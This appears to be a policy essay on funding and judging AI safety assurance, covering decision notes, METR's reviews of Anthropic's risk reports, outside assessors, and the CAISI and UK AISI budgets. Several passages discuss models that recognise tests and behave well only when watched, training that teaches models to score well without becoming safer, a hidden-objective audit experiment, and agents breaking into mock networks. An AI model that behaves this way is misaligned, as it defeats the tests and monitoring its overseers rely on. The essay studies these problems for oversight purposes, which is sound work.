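A decision note can also help directors ask better questions. In *Inexpert Supervision*, which draws on interviews with 20 directors and 18 security experts, the experts said that boards without expertise often ask questions like "How are we doing?" If the note gives directors three priced options, they can at least ask why one is cheaper.

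Teams can also demonstrate the risk, for example by letting the executive watch the agent break into a mock clinic. This makes the risk vivid, but an executive who watches one success doesn't see the four failures, and vividness may not change many minds. In two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to imagine a personal scenario about a long-term risk. The risk felt closer to them than to people who read an expert's description, by a bit more than a third of a standard deviation, but the effect on attitudes was less dependable.

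A risk rating such as "high" is quick to read, but an executive can't tell from it how much risk £300,000 would remove. Murray and colleagues complained that the scorecard for OpenAI's o1 model didn't translate its indicators into real-world harms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It makes assumptions easier to find, but it can run to many pages, so it probably works better to support a decision note than to replace one. A spoken briefing lets the executive ask questions, but they may remember only the most alarming number.

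None of these studies compares how the formats affect what decision-makers approve. A government could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning officials to receive the same invented finding as a rating, a demonstration or a decision note, then asking them how they would divide a fixed budget.

### What it costs to persuade

Executives sometimes ask for numbers that nobody can provide. Duran and colleagues interviewed an advocate who wrote proposals for research on inclusion and sustainability, and whose boss wanted to know how much carbon the research itself would remove. Security chiefs in *'Cyber security is a dark art'* were also frustrated by pressure to quantify risks that have no clear measure.

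A team under this pressure may supply a number anyway. Opdenbusch and colleagues quote a security chief from an earlier study who got nothing by telling leaders the work needed time but succeeded by showing them results from simulated phishing emails. Security chiefs in that study knew that some figures they reported had no value. Once a team wins money with such a figure, it has to keep reporting it and may start choosing work that improves it.

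Even an honest estimate can start to look too precise as people pass it on. The invented team wrote "£2 million to £20 million". By the third meeting, somebody may have put the central £6 million into a spreadsheet next to the £1.5 million in lost sales, as if the two were equally certain. If the finance chief later discovers that the number of criminal groups was a guess, they may stop trusting the test results too. The team can reduce this risk by attaching its table of assumptions and saying which assumption it trusts least.

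Advocates may also soften a finding to keep a relationship. One told product teams, "I'm not here to block you", which is a sensible way to begin but becomes awkward if the tests show that the release should be blocked. A manager might similarly change "broke into 6 of 10 mock company networks" in the decision note to "showed improved performance on security tasks", which is accurate but too vague to inform the decision. *Inexpert Supervision* suggests that directors without expertise are less able to notice when a security chief has filtered a report. If the team attaches the evaluator's original three sentences, a sceptical director can show them to someone who understands them.

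Advocacy is also hard on the advocates, several of whom said the setbacks felt personal. One complained that leaders said they loved responsible AI but set no formal targets for it and rarely recognised the people who did it. Duran and colleagues want companies to make advocacy a recognised, rewarded part of people's jobs, and eventually to make it unnecessary. Until then, advocates limit their effort. One now works mainly with colleagues who already care, because trying to persuade the others was too draining. That is understandable, but it means the product teams least interested in responsible AI get the least scrutiny.

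## Whether decision-makers can tell good assurance from bad

An executive can understand the whole note about the AI agent and still refuse the £300,000. The team has shown that the agent broke into six mock networks, but not that longer tests would find anything new or that the filter would stop many criminals.

### When a refusal is reasonable

A tester can have an excellent record without being able to spot dangerous AI systems. Suppose one of 20 systems has a dangerous flaw. A tester who approves all 20 is right about 19, and the flaw in the other may not cause trouble for years. A funder should therefore ask what share of dangerous systems a test catches. Testers can rarely answer, because they have no large collection of systems known to be dangerous.

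Methods for assessing frontier models are especially unsettled. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has an established way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to score well. Cotra has done this kind of work, having helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

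A bad test can also do harm beyond its price. If a dangerous system passes, executives may release it sooner or drop a safeguard. The £300,000 could instead have paid for repairs to known security holes, which engineers could have checked within weeks. An executive who prefers the repairs may care about safety as much as the testers.

This argument is weaker against a team that can measure how much it detects, for example by looking for flaws planted as a test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams who weren't told what it was. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data, did not. A funder could ask an assurance team to run a small test like this before paying for a large programme. Natural flaws may be harder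 to recognise than planted ones, so a good result wouldn't prove much about the team's ability to find them, but a funder would have good reason to refuse a team that missed most of the planted ones.

Weaknesses in an assurance method can be a reason to fund work on it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play, so it offered grants to improve them, typically of $0.2 million to $5 million. A funder can also decline to buy another round of an unproven test but pay for research into whether the test works.

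### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Funders may also have to judge a long written argument that a developer's models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment (goals the company didn't intend) that shows up across most situations and that nobody has noticed. It bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models received, and tests of their behavior.

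Individually, two of the four arguments support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic itself lists a possible one: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could make several lines of evidence misleading at once. A finance chief might reasonably assume that four arguments are better than one, and is unlikely to notice this problem.

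Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, with safeguards and alignment training contributing less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

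An executive who hears only that the risk is low might cut the safety budget. That would be a mistake if the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, since the next model may not have the same limits. But the review also gives sceptics some support, because it provides little reason to think that past spending on safeguards and alignment training kept people safe. The best use of new money may be to develop better ways of detecting misalignment rather than to run the existing tests more often.

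The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but not investigate the company themselves.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about the risk that AI will automate AI research. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. By November METR had seen much more of the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models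 and its overall rate of progress. Even experts with access to the same private data could disagree about whether the company had reached its threshold.

### Choosing which research to fund

If a funder decides to pay for better detection methods, someone has to choose between proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well people and AI models make that choice. They asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a preferred one in each.

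Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, while guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. An executive who asks a chatbot which safety project to fund is therefore getting advice not much better than chance.

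A funder can probably improve on the human figure of 77% by asking several researchers. If three researchers each agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority will agree with it about 87% of the time. Researchers who trained together probably share some mistakes, which would make the gain smaller, so the funder should preferably ask people from different places.

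However, the 77% figure probably overstates how good human judgement is, because the study left out pairs on which researchers had no strong view, and a funder has to decide those too. The figure measures agreement between researchers, who could agree and still be wrong, since nobody ran all the proposed experiments to see which taught them most. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, by the commenter's own calculation, and that the model used little computing and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time.

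The study didn't include finance chiefs or ministers. They would probably do worse than specialists, so they need advice. The specialists who can give it often want grants themselves or work with people who do.

### How a cheap test can defend its own budget

Cheap tests are less likely to produce a worrying result, which is a problem if a funder wants to see one before paying for more tests. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same models increasingly large computing budgets, measured in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), and recorded how their scores changed.

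AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens per task, and some took up to 50 million. One mock network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular had earlier found a similar pattern in separate sets of tests.

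The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with how long a skilled person would take to do it. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a security official most wants to know about.

AISI also estimated the longest cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the 2.5-million-token result would underestimate the length of task these models can complete by a factor of about seven.

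Suppose a government testing body has the money for only 2.5 million tokens per task. It reports two hours, the minister decides that the risk is modest, and the body gets no extra funding. The next year it tests a better model with the same token budget. Newer models gain more from extra computing, so the test misses more than it did before, and the minister is still reassured. AISI found that the past year's progress looked about 60% steeper with the larger token budget, so a body limited to the smaller one would also underestimate how quickly models were improving.

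Reassuring scores may lead to smaller budgets, because a minister who sees a good result has an obvious reason to spend the money elsewhere, such as on hospitals. This is an inference that AISI's researchers don't make, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

Testers can partly solve this problem by reporting scores at several token budgets. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with half a million tokens, 35% with a million and 50% with 2.5 million. Its score is still rising at the largest budget, so even a minister who knows nothing about hacking can see that the final figure is a minimum. If the three scores were 48%, 50% and 50%, the minister would have fairly good grounds to refuse a larger test. AISI found this pattern on a set of healthcare questions, where scores stopped improving before the model reached the usual budget.

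If a model's performance keeps improving as the test budget grows, testers could always ask for more money. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a larger budget stops improving performance, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If this works, a finance ministry will have a reason to cap spending. The cap should also depend on how many tokens attackers can afford, which will increase as tokens get cheaper.

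### The market for outside assurance

A company that doesn't trust its own judgement of a test can hire an outside assessor, but it then has to judge the assessor. Suppose a careful assessment is worth £1 million to the company and costs the assessor £600,000, while a careless one is worth £100,000 and costs £50,000. If the company can't tell them apart and thinks half the assessors are careful, it will pay at most the average value, £550,000, which is less than a careful assessment costs.

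At that price a careful assessor loses £50,000 on every job and leaves the market. The company then realises that mostly careless assessors remain, and won't pay more than £100,000. Both sides lose, because the company would have paid £700,000 for a careful assessment if it could have recognised one. The economist George Akerlof (1970) explained this process in *The Market for "Lemons"* with the example of used cars whose buyers can't detect hidden faults.

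Reputation can prevent such a collapse. But while a garage that sells bad cars loses customers within months, an assessor who misses a rare, catastrophic flaw may collect fees for years before anyone finds out. Assessors of common faults, such as a chatbot giving wrong refund terms, should find it easier to earn a good reputation.

Some buyers don't want a careful assessment. If a company only needs a certificate to show its customers, it may prefer the assessor who finds the fewest problems, and being able to recognise quality would help it avoid the strict ones. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes demand to regulation, legal liability and market expectations, and predicts that demand will grow as assessors improve. But assessors need paying customers in order to improve, so the market may stay small for a long time without outside support.

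In 2022 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its *Industry Temperature Check*, in which companies described a lack of knowledge, skills and guidance as barriers to using AI assurance. Three years later the government was still unsure about the quality of the services assurance firms were selling.

### Who pays the assessor and who controls access

An assessor that takes a fee from the company it examines has a reason to be gentle, but refusing the fee doesn't make an assessor independent. METR received no payment for its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff, and it could edit METR's summary. The terms changed over the following two months:

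| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | information from Anthropic, plus ten business days of access for METR's own tests | could review and edit |
| October: misalignment | the internal version of the risk report | could veto or redact, but did neither |
| November: speed of AI research | extensive private data | could redact, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

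METR saw the most evidence in November, but its readers couldn't check much of what had persuaded it. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, describing it as confidential information that could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. This seems an easy and useful condition for any assessor to demand, because readers at least learn where the gaps are.

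Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that safety information could help malicious actors and that details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. The company responds by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and letting it publish its conclusions. It also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine and to be financially and operationally independent of it.

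Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its office is also in a shared research centre that hosts some employees of AI labs. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside.

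The objection about authority is hard to answer, since a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. The social ties may matter less than Gyges thinks. Jurkovic and colleagues published a harsh assessment while Anthropic held a veto, which a captured assessor wouldn't normally do. But one published review can't settle the matter, because the public may never hear of reviews that developers veto. Few people can do this work, and excluding everyone with friends at a frontier developer might leave no competent assessors.

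Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the developer. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. But publishing is difficult when the most persuasive evidence is also the most valuable to competitors, as the November redactions show.

### What older professions suggest

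Advocates of a better assurance market usually propose standards for the work, certificates for the people or companies that meet them, accreditation for the bodies that issue certificates, and rules that guarantee access. Financial auditors have had most of these for decades.

Standards help because they define what an assessor has to check. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow published rules, and another auditor can repeat the check. AI assessors have nothing as precise for misalignment. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims while developers' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. This may be why some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed were protective of the word "audit". A formal standard makes much more sense for a bank's lending model, where the methods are settled.

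Even good standards don't stop a client from influencing its auditor. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for audit work in 2000 and $27 million for other services, then collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. In 2002 the US Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, made board committees responsible for hiring them, and set up a regulator to inspect their work. In 2023 the regulator's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support at least part of its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, auditing is an old profession with detailed rules, and clients could easily have missed the problems the inspectors found.

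The UK government hopes to move towards professional certification for people who do AI assurance. A certificate could show a buyer that an assessor understands machine learning and follows a code of ethics, which would rule out some of the worst candidates. The buyer still wouldn't know how many dangerous systems the assessor's tests catch, because nobody knows that yet.

Certifying companies has a different weakness, which is that a company can hide what it does from inspectors. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse for more than a decade. In 2010 French regulators found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hiding it before TÜV's inspectors visited. Public authorities had approved TÜV to do this work, but that didn't prevent the deception either. An AI developer could similarly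 have well-documented safety procedures and show assessors a safer version of its model than the one it sells. To catch this, an assessor would need to choose which version to test, preferably without warning.

There is better evidence for changing who pays the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in which some plants were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central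 fund would achieve without the repeat measurements.

A group of AI developers could pay into a fund that assigns assessors to them. The fund could check the assessors' work by planting flaws in some of the models they test. This would be harder than checking a pollution reading by measuring the smoke again, but it would show what share of the planted flaws each assessor finds. Buyers who could see those detection rates would have a reason to pay more for a careful assessor.

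Assessors would still need access to developers. British company auditors have a legal right to see a company's books and to demand explanations from its staff, while an AI assessor usually has to negotiate access with the developer. Partnership on AI suggests that customers who insist on assured products could persuade developers to grant access, but that governments may have to act more directly. A small customer has little chance of persuading a frontier developer, especially one that is turning subscribers away.

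## How government testing bodies get their budgets

If customers can't make a frontier developer cooperate with assessors, a government can employ testers whose pay doesn't depend on the developer. In the United States, these testers work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that maintains official measurements and develops technical standards. CAISI's budget is a small part of NIST's, and Congress funds NIST through a bill that also funds the FBI and NASA. In 2026 that bill totaled $78 billion, with at most $10 million for CAISI.

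### From a request to money in the account

A chart in Szakal (2025), in *NIST Budget Update*, follows NIST's money through roughly these steps:

1. NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department. CAISI has to compete with NIST's other laboratories to get into it.
2. Commerce sends its own request to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which replies with the amounts it will accept.
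3. The president sends a budget to Congress. This is a proposal and has no legal force.
4. Committees in the House and the Senate each amend and approve their own version of the spending bill, a step called markup.
5. The two chambers agree on one text, and the president signs it. This is the appropriation.
6. NIST drafts a spending plan. Commerce, the White House and Congress review it before NIST gets the money.

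The budget process is slow for a field that changes every few months. In June 2025, NIST was about to start planning for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The White House finished the resulting budget request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models that greatly increased officials' interest in testing.

Congress often fails to approve agency budgets by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at about the previous year's level. This does more harm to a new testing body than to an established laboratory, which can manage on last year's budget for a while. The new body is trying to grow from a very small budget, and agencies generally can't start new activities under a stopgap.

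The 2026 budget shows how long this can take. The fiscal year began in October 2025 with a record-breaking government shutdown, and the Senate didn't pass the final bill until 15 January. Agencies then had 45 days from enactment to submit spending plans, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST could therefore have submitted its plan on time in March, five months into the fiscal year. A March timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) also includes an executive branch review of the plan.

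An agency doesn't necessarily lose funding that arrives late. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records $81 million of unspent research money that the agency carried over from 2025 into 2026. But CAISI can't hire a tester in October with money that arrives in March, and by March the public may have been using the autumn's new models for months.

### CAISI's budget since 2024

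Congress gave NIST $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute in 2024, while cutting the agency's overall budget by more than 10%. The next three years went like this:

| Fiscal year | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's work on AI | no increase |
| 2026 | NIST's research budget cut from $857 million to $707 million | research budget of $844 million, with at least $55 million for AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI |
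| 2027 | CAISI's budget raised from $11 million to $28 million | undecided in mid-November 2026 |

Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* describes how the Senate's appropriations committee agreed to the full 2025 request, while the House version would have given NIST $83.5 million less than it wanted. The two chambers never settled the difference, and Congress passed a full-year stopgap that held NIST's research budget at $857 million. NIST planned to find $10 million for AI within that budget. By May 2025, it had also lost about 420 employees, mostly through schemes that encouraged people to leave.

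In 2026 Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, of which "up to" $10 million could go to CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI $6 million and still followed the instruction.

AI is the only research area at NIST with a programme increase in the 2027 request. The request raises AI spending from $56 million to $73 million and adds 34 posts, while cutting quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. CAISI's managers may be pleased, but the increase gives their colleagues in other laboratories a reason to resent them, and it is an obvious source of money for members of Congress who want to reverse the cuts.

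The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in May in a 32–28 party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). According to Gates and Szakal's June update, that version gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the White House requested and $119 million less than in 2026. With that total, CAISI can get its full increase only if other laboratories lose funding.

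The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November. Its summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for CAISI. A week later, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that negotiations were continuing and that the current stopgap would expire on 11 December. By then, CAISI will have operated for 72 days of the new fiscal year at roughly its old funding level. Even if Congress eventually grants the full $28 million request, CAISI will have had about $3.4 million less to spend over those days than the request would have provided.

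### Why people quote different figures for the same budget

Articles about CAISI give its 2026 budget as $10 million, $11 million or $15 million. The 2026 spending agreement sets a maximum of $10 million. NIST's own figure is $11 million, which it uses as the starting point for its 2027 request. The extra $1 million probably comes from elsewhere in NIST, since the agency's figure for all its AI work is also $1 million above the amount Congress named.

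The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. It includes half of a $10 million loan for 2025 and 2026 from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. All three figures are reasonable, but an advocate who wants to show how much the 2027 request would add should compare it with $11 million, because the loan was temporary.

The request appears as both $27 million and $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) adds a $16.053 million expansion to the existing $11 million, for a total of about $27 million. NIST's $28 million figure seems to include a further $0.947 million adjustment to the running costs of its AI work. The committee's paper also describes $11 million as part of the expansion, but subtracting the expansion from its $27 million total still leaves an existing budget of about $11 million.

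The loan was one way around the annual process, and IFP suggests others. Other agencies could lend CAISI staff or pay it to run evaluations, and CAISI could draw on a Commerce fund for one-off investments. NIST's leaders could also move money from other laboratories, and IFP estimates that about 70% of the research account is flexible. But the 2026 agreement doesn't let agencies cut any programme it lists without the appropriations committees' approval. These routes are more useful for covering a one-year shortfall than for building a permanent staff.

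### What $84 million would pay for

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. It based this figure on how many people CAISI would need for each task assigned by the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary. It also spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with the staffing of similar bodies.

| Item | Yearly cost |
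|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overhead, contractors and compute | up to $32 million |
| Total | up to $84 million |

IFP assumes that each person costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. The four main tasks cost $52 million, enough to pay for about 150 people at that rate. IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overheads. To that new total it adds 10% for contractors and 8% for compute. Applying these rules to the $52 million gives $74–79 million, so IFP's figure of $84 million is somewhat generous by its own method.

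At $84 million for about 170 people, the cost per person is roughly $500,000, including compute and contractors. That looks realistic, since NIST's 2027 request works out at about $470,000 for each new post.

Two other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. IFP expects CAISI to use an evaluation for many years before it needs a major update, but the UK's AI Security Institute has already outgrown one cyber range. IFP also allows only $5–6 million for compute, which may not cover long runs on the hardest tasks. If CAISI needed four times as much compute, it would need roughly another $16 million.

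The list of tasks could also be too long. The Action Plan recommends most of them without legally requiring them, and IFP accepts that companies already do general capability testing well. IFP also estimated that a smaller version of CAISI would cost $26 million. It would run basic evaluations and set basic standards but have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The 2027 request would fund almost exactly that version.

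IFP's comparison with the UK is less convincing. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as the UK does. But UK public spending is around £1.35 trillion a year and US federal spending is around $7 trillion, so the US equivalent of the UK institute's £66 million is roughly $340 million. IFP may have used a narrower definition of the UK budget. One country's share of spending is also weak evidence of what another needs, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country.

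The $84 million is a decent estimate of what a particular list of tasks would cost. It doesn't measure how much harm those tasks would prevent, so a finance official could accept the cost of every task and still ask whether the whole list is worth funding.

### The UK's five-year budget

The UK gave its AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then set its budget at £60 million a year until 2029/30. That is around $80 million a year, almost three times what the White House requested for CAISI. The Treasury agrees budgets with departments for several years at a time in a spending review. Parliament still votes on the money each year, and a later government could change the plan, but the institute's managers know roughly what they will have in 2029.

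This certainty saves money and lets the institute offer a researcher a three-year post, start building a test that won't be ready until the following year, and reserve compute in advance. If a supplier gave a 30% discount on £6 million of compute a year in return for a three-year commitment, the institute would save £1.8 million a year. CAISI would struggle to make the same commitment while waiting to learn whether its budget will be $11 million or $28 million.

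The disadvantage is that £60 million buys less each year. With 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26. Together with the initial cut from £66 million, that is a 16% fall in real terms, or 19% with 3% inflation.

The cost of testing may also rise faster than general inflation. Suppose the institute spends £6 million on compute in 2026/27. Three years later, each test needs 20 times as many tokens, but the price of a token has halved every year, to an eighth of what it was. The same number of tests would then cost £15 million, so the institute would have to take £9 million from staff and other spending. If the token price had fallen to a twentieth instead, the tests would still cost £6 million. Nobody can predict testing costs well enough to set a sensible figure for 2029, so a fixed settlement would work better if the Treasury agreed in advance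 to review it when those costs change.

In 2026 an Australian MP argued for spending up to A$100 million (roughly £50 million) a year on AI safety work. Australia has about 40% of the UK's population, and at that level it would spend about twice as much per person as the UK. A smaller country has to spend more per person to test the same models, unless it specialises and shares results with its allies.

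In Australia, as in the UK, only the government can propose new public spending, so an MP who isn't a minister has to persuade a minister to fund a testing body. A US senator on the appropriations committee, by contrast, can try to add the money to a bill.

### Whether campaigns made a difference

More than 90 groups, including OpenAI, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union, supported the 2025 request for $47.7 million, and the Senate committee agreed. The money still didn't arrive because Congress didn't finish a normal spending bill, and a letter about NIST's budget could hardly have prevented that.

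The following year's campaign appeared to go better. According to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, the 2026 bill raised NIST's budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. The advocacy group that published the announcement, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had organised a letter from two dozen organisations asking for more funding. But $663 million of the $690 million increase was for earmarks, which are local projects that members of Congress choose. Another $40 million was for maintaining NIST's buildings, and its research budget fell by $13 million.

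The letter may have helped protect the $55 million for AI within that smaller research budget. But the money may have been safe without it, because the White House already considered AI a priority and NIST was already protecting its AI work from cuts elsewhere. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and the subcommittee responsible for NIST. They asked for more money for NIST and CAISI but didn't give a figure, perhaps because a vague request is easier for 26 organisations to sign. Such a request is also easier for a committee to ignore, since its staff have to put a specific number in the bill. Three weeks later the committee approved a bill with less money for NIST's laboratories. The letter didn't prompt the proposed increase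 to CAISI's budget either, because the White House had prepared its request earlier.

IFP's costed list is specific enough for legislators to cut from or add to. In June Representative Jay Obernolte proposed authorising $100 million a year for CAISI, arguing that it had too many responsibilities for the $20 million in his own bill. IFP makes the same argument, but Obernolte could easily have reached it independently.

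Members of Congress write to appropriators too. Their letters probably have more influence than an outside group's, because a committee chair may need the signatories' votes on something else. But members sign letters for many programmes and lose little by it, so a signature doesn't show that they would give anything up for CAISI.

Showing that any of these efforts affected funding would require comparing drafts of a bill from before and after a letter arrived, or interviewing the committee staff who chose the figures. Comparing CAISI with NIST programmes that had similar campaigns but less White House support would also help. If quantum researchers lobbied just as hard for 2027 and still faced a $28 million cut, the administration's priorities would explain CAISI's proposed increase better than the campaign does.

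### The case against a much larger budget

Obernolte withdrew the $100 million proposal. "It is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required," he said, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee then approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 with the original $20 million a year through 2032. The bill would only authorise this spending. Authorisation gives a programme a legal basis and a suggested budget, but appropriators can still provide less, or nothing.

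Obernolte and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, both wanted more than $20 million, so their hesitation was about the amount and the bill's chances of passing. A more sceptical legislator could object that CAISI would have to grow too quickly. IFP's version would employ about 170 people, nearly twice the 93 posts in NIST's whole AI programme in 2026. NIST expects its 34 proposed new posts to provide only 25 person-years of work in 2027. If Congress gave CAISI $84 million at once, much of it might sit unspent or go to contractors whose work CAISI had too few experts to check.

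The 2027 request cuts NIST's core measurement work by $53 million. That work helps manufacturers make parts that fit together and hospitals give the right dose of radiation. Someone who cares about public safety could reasonably prefer protecting these services to expanding AI tests whose detection rate nobody knows.

These are good arguments against moving from $11 million to $84 million in a single year. They are much weaker against the $28 million request, which would pay for basic testing and a manageable number of new staff. CAISI could then report how many models it had to leave untested, how many tests it had to stop early, and how long it took to fill each post, which would give Congress a better basis for choosing the next figure than it had in June.

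## Political backing, mandate and independence of government testing bodies

CAISI can give Congress those figures only if its superiors allow it. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed, although the White House also asked Congress that year to more than double CAISI's budget.

Testers also need a sponsor with enough influence to protect them, a legal basis that outlasts the sponsor, models to test, and permission to report what they find. Their pay must be high enough to keep at least some engineers who have offers from AI companies. The UK and the United States announced testing bodies, both called the AI Safety Institute, within days of each other in November 2023, but the British one has had much steadier support since.

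### The UK institute and the prime minister

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government promised £100 million in April 2023. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak, which was rare for the head of a unit with hardly any staff. That month Sunak also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models. The taskforce had no legal power to demand access and no research record that might have persuaded the companies to grant it, so the prime minister's involvement was probably decisive.

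Public results took longer. AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. By then Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives, and in February 2025 the new government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute.

UK AISI is still close to the prime minister. It says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. It also says it runs like a start-up inside government. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities, and priority access to public supercomputers.

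Higher pay presumably helped the institute hire. In 2025 it advertised total pay of about £145,000 for its most senior researchers, roughly half of it a technical skills allowance on top of a civil service salary. That is around $190,000, close to the salary IFP assumed for CAISI's staff, so pay can't be the main reason for the British advantage. The same salary may be more competitive in London, though, because rival offers there are usually lower than in San Francisco.

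Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The UK institute may be better at finding them, as it has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. But CAISI may also have reported vulnerabilities privately, or in classified settings whose results the companies couldn't publish.

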